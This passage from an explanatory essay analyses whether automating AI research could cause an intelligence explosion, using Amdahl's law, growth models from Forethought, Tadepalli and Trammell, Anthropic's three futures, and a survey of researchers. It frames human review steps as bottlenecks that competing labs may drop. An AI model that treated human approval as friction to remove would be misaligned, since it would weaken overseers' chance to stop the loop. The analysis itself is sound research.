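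If each generation also needs two weeks of human review, the tenth arrives after about 28.6 months instead of 24. By then the AI's part takes about 17 hours, so human review takes up nearly all of the time. The loop can never produce more than 26 generations a year, which is still extremely fast, but there is no longer a date by which infinitely many would have arrived. A three-month review would delay the tenth generation by two and a half years and allow at most four generations a year.

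Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a more general version of this limit. His model has a number *R*, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If *R* is above 1, an improvement in AI leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle, and so on. Adding researchers or chips makes these gains grow faster, but their growth rate can never exceed:

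ln(*R*) ÷ *τ*

Here *τ* is the length of a development cycle. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes two weeks, the gains can double every two weeks but no faster.

In this model, people can affect the loop by taking time or by rejecting changes. Taking time lengthens the cycle, which slows an explosion without preventing it. Rejecting changes reduces the share of improvements that reach the next model, which lowers *R*. If *R* would be 1.5 with every improvement accepted, reviewers who let through only 60% of the gains would bring it down to 0.9, and the explosion would die out. A supervisor who approves every change after two weeks therefore restrains an explosion much less than one who often rejects changes.

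The two-week example also assumes that the review never gets longer. If reviewers had to examine every experiment, and each generation doubled the number of experiments, the tenth review would take almost 20 years. A laboratory could avoid this by hiring more reviewers or checking a smaller share of the work. Anthropic's reviewers already read at most about one agent transcript in a million. Needing people only as supervisors may therefore delay the loop by a few months, but the loop cannot keep accelerating if every experiment needs a human partner.

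### The condition for a software explosion

An intelligence explosion might not happen even if no step needs people, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a loop in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so only the software (algorithms, training methods and data) can improve. Forethought concludes that progress accelerates if software more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

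Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last one, it arrives sooner. Forethought's simplified example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. If each needs three times as many papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

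Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, and with *r* = 3, each takes 37% less time.

Forethought estimates *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. The central estimates include 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because past researchers had more computing power every year. The lower range is consistent with either an intelligence explosion or progress that dies down.

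A fixed human input changes the result even if *r* is well above 1. This would happen in Forethought's explosive example if people did a fixed 5% of the work, as in Amdahl's law.

| Doubling of software | Time with AI alone | Time with a fixed human part |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Fifth | 0.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Tenth | 0.15 months | 4.0 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 months | 18.5 months |

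With the human part, doublings get faster until the fifth and then slow down, because research output is approaching its limit of 20 times the original while each doubling still needs 50% more papers than the one before. The same eventually happens for any value of *r*, so a fixed human input that AI cannot replace eventually slows every software explosion. By then, however, software in this example has become about a thousand times more efficient, in a year and a half.

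### When the human part keeps shrinking

The human part may not stay fixed, since AI took over a great deal of Anthropic's research within six months. Tadepalli's model allows for this by letting AI improve in both capability (how many of the research tasks it can do) and efficiency (how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do). For an explosion, both have to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

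In this model, people always do some of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough. Frey's condition that people become unnecessary at every link may be right for a last invention, but an intelligence explosion could begin while people are still needed at some links.

Tadepalli uses METR's data to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

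On these figures, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency about 1.07 times as fast. The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli also tried 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both rates were fast enough in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are poor and mostly describe the past.

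The capability estimate also depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. Deciding to abandon a line of research may take only an afternoon, but it requires a kind of judgement that AI agents have lacked in tests. If such decisions remain a fixed share of the work, AI could complete longer and longer tasks without the human share approaching zero.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, this works out at only about 9% per point:

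4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The loop was therefore probably too weak over that period to sustain the acceleration alone. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because AI can greatly speed up research even if it can't keep it accelerating by itself. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has recently been worth more.

They add that progress could come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Amdahl's law also applies here, to the software itself. Once the improved process uses almost no computing power, training is about twice as efficient overall, and further work on that process brings little more. For progress to continue, either AI has to learn to improve the other process or people have to improve it.

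### Limits that would remain without people

Removing people would not remove every bottleneck. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are. But two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one. Trammell compares research to improving a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and then try others.

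Progress therefore depends on how much research effort is available and how much of it can usefully happen at once. Trammell calls the means of dividing and combining the work "parallelization technology" and describes three possibilities. If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

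AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share complete records of their work. But copies tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Niels Bohr, who thought differently, might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. The agents in Anthropic's weak-teacher project also converged on a few approaches until people gave them different starting points. If a few people can provide that variety, they could be useful in a very large AI workforce even if each AI is a better researcher than they are.

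Trammell still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, and thinks researchers could measure the coordination limit. They could give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and see at what group size adding agents stops helping.

Computing power is the other main limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. A million AI researchers would have to share the available chips to test their new ideas, and would also need some of those chips to run.

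Forethought replies that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training takes months but could get shorter. If software became 30 times more efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a model that needs ten times as much computation.

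This reply is weaker if better software depends on having more chips. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who explained a roughly 7,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. They attributed all but a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. With a fixed stock of chips, such gains might soon run out. A more hopeful explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year.

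These limits affect how much a human step slows the loop, because people delay it only when everything else is ready before they finish. If a training run takes two months and reviewers can study the plans for the next run during that time, their two weeks of work add no delay.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three ways AI development could go. Progress could stall, because AI never acquires the judgement of a great researcher or because chips and electricity run short. AI could take over most of the work while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Or AI could become capable of full recursive self-improvement and build its own successors. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points towards the second outcome.

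Amdahl's law describes the second future well, but it also casts doubt on some of Anthropic's predictions. Anthropic suggests that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If each piece of work needs a fixed human part, people can do no more than 1% of the work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. But Anthropic imagines people spending most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that involves setting direction. A human share of 1% limits the speed-up to 100 times, and a share of 9% limits it to about 11 times. Larger speed-ups would need a smaller human share, or AI that can partly make up for a shortage of human direction.

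The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's claim that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste. Each person would direct more work than before. But if the human share stopped shrinking, this would be a single large gain in speed, and progress would stop accelerating once the laboratory had made full use of it.

In the third future there is no human share, and Anthropic expects the pace to depend on computing power and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. Trammell's coordination limit would apply too. A laboratory could still keep a human approval step for safety. A two-week step in each generation would delay the laboratory by about five months over ten generations, which is a short delay for ten chances to stop. But competitors without such a step would get ahead by those five months, and by more with each later generation.

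### A fast laboratory and a slow world

Economists who expect weak links to hold AI back mostly write about the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy of many tasks, each of which can hold back the rest. They estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, but the tasks people keep increasingly limit growth.

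The resulting forecasts are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable only after 2100. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Other economists disagree about how long the weak links will last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts these papers with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, the result depends on how quickly the human part shrinks.

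That could happen much sooner in a laboratory than in the economy, where many slow steps have little to do with thinking. If a drug takes three years to discover and nine to test and approve, an AI that discovered it in a day would still leave patients waiting nine years instead of twelve. Anthropic accepts this, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. It has already seen a milder case in computer security, where Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks and the slow step is now repairing them.

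Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) say in *When AI Builds AI* that the delay between rapid progress in a laboratory and wider change depends partly on how much data AI needs to learn a new task, and on whether experts in a field have to work by trial and error, with each experiment building on the last. A long delay would give governments time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that AI progress could speed up in narrow, easily checked work such as coding and mathematics before it speeds up elsewhere.

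The bottlenecks that slow AI's economic benefits offer less protection against its harms. Jones points out that production needs every step to work, but breaking one step is enough to do damage. An AI that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could help factories or hospitals work faster.

### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an independent developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive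 growth than those at the leading laboratories.

One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Given Amdahl's law, one would expect this of a company in a race. Of the twenty researchers who gave a clear answer about whether laboratories would release models able to do AI research, half expected laboratories to keep such models to themselves. Outsiders might then not know how few people were still involved.

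The survey is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. The team chose some invitees because they had published on self-improving AI, and found others through personal contacts. The interviews also predate most of the progress of 2026.

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also ended in disagreement. Some participants expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and others expected slower progress that would level off earlier. Everyone could look at the same evidence, but they had different ideas of how AI research works. The report sets out four:

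- AI does more and more of the research, and its improvements build on one another until progress explodes.
- AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements become too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- Research keeps needing new kinds of human work, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

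Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because both sides can explain away unexpected results. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expected slow progress saw a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI automates another task, one side sees a step towards full automation, and the other sees that only an easy task has been automated and the hard ones remain.

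This warning is fair for bottlenecks that nobody has reached yet, but some measurements would still narrow the disagreement. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, while knowing how easily AI can replace people would remove only 2%. Laboratories could also record what their researchers do with the time AI saves them. If they keep moving to new kinds of work that AI cannot do, the human share may stay well above zero no matter how many of today's tasks AI takes over.
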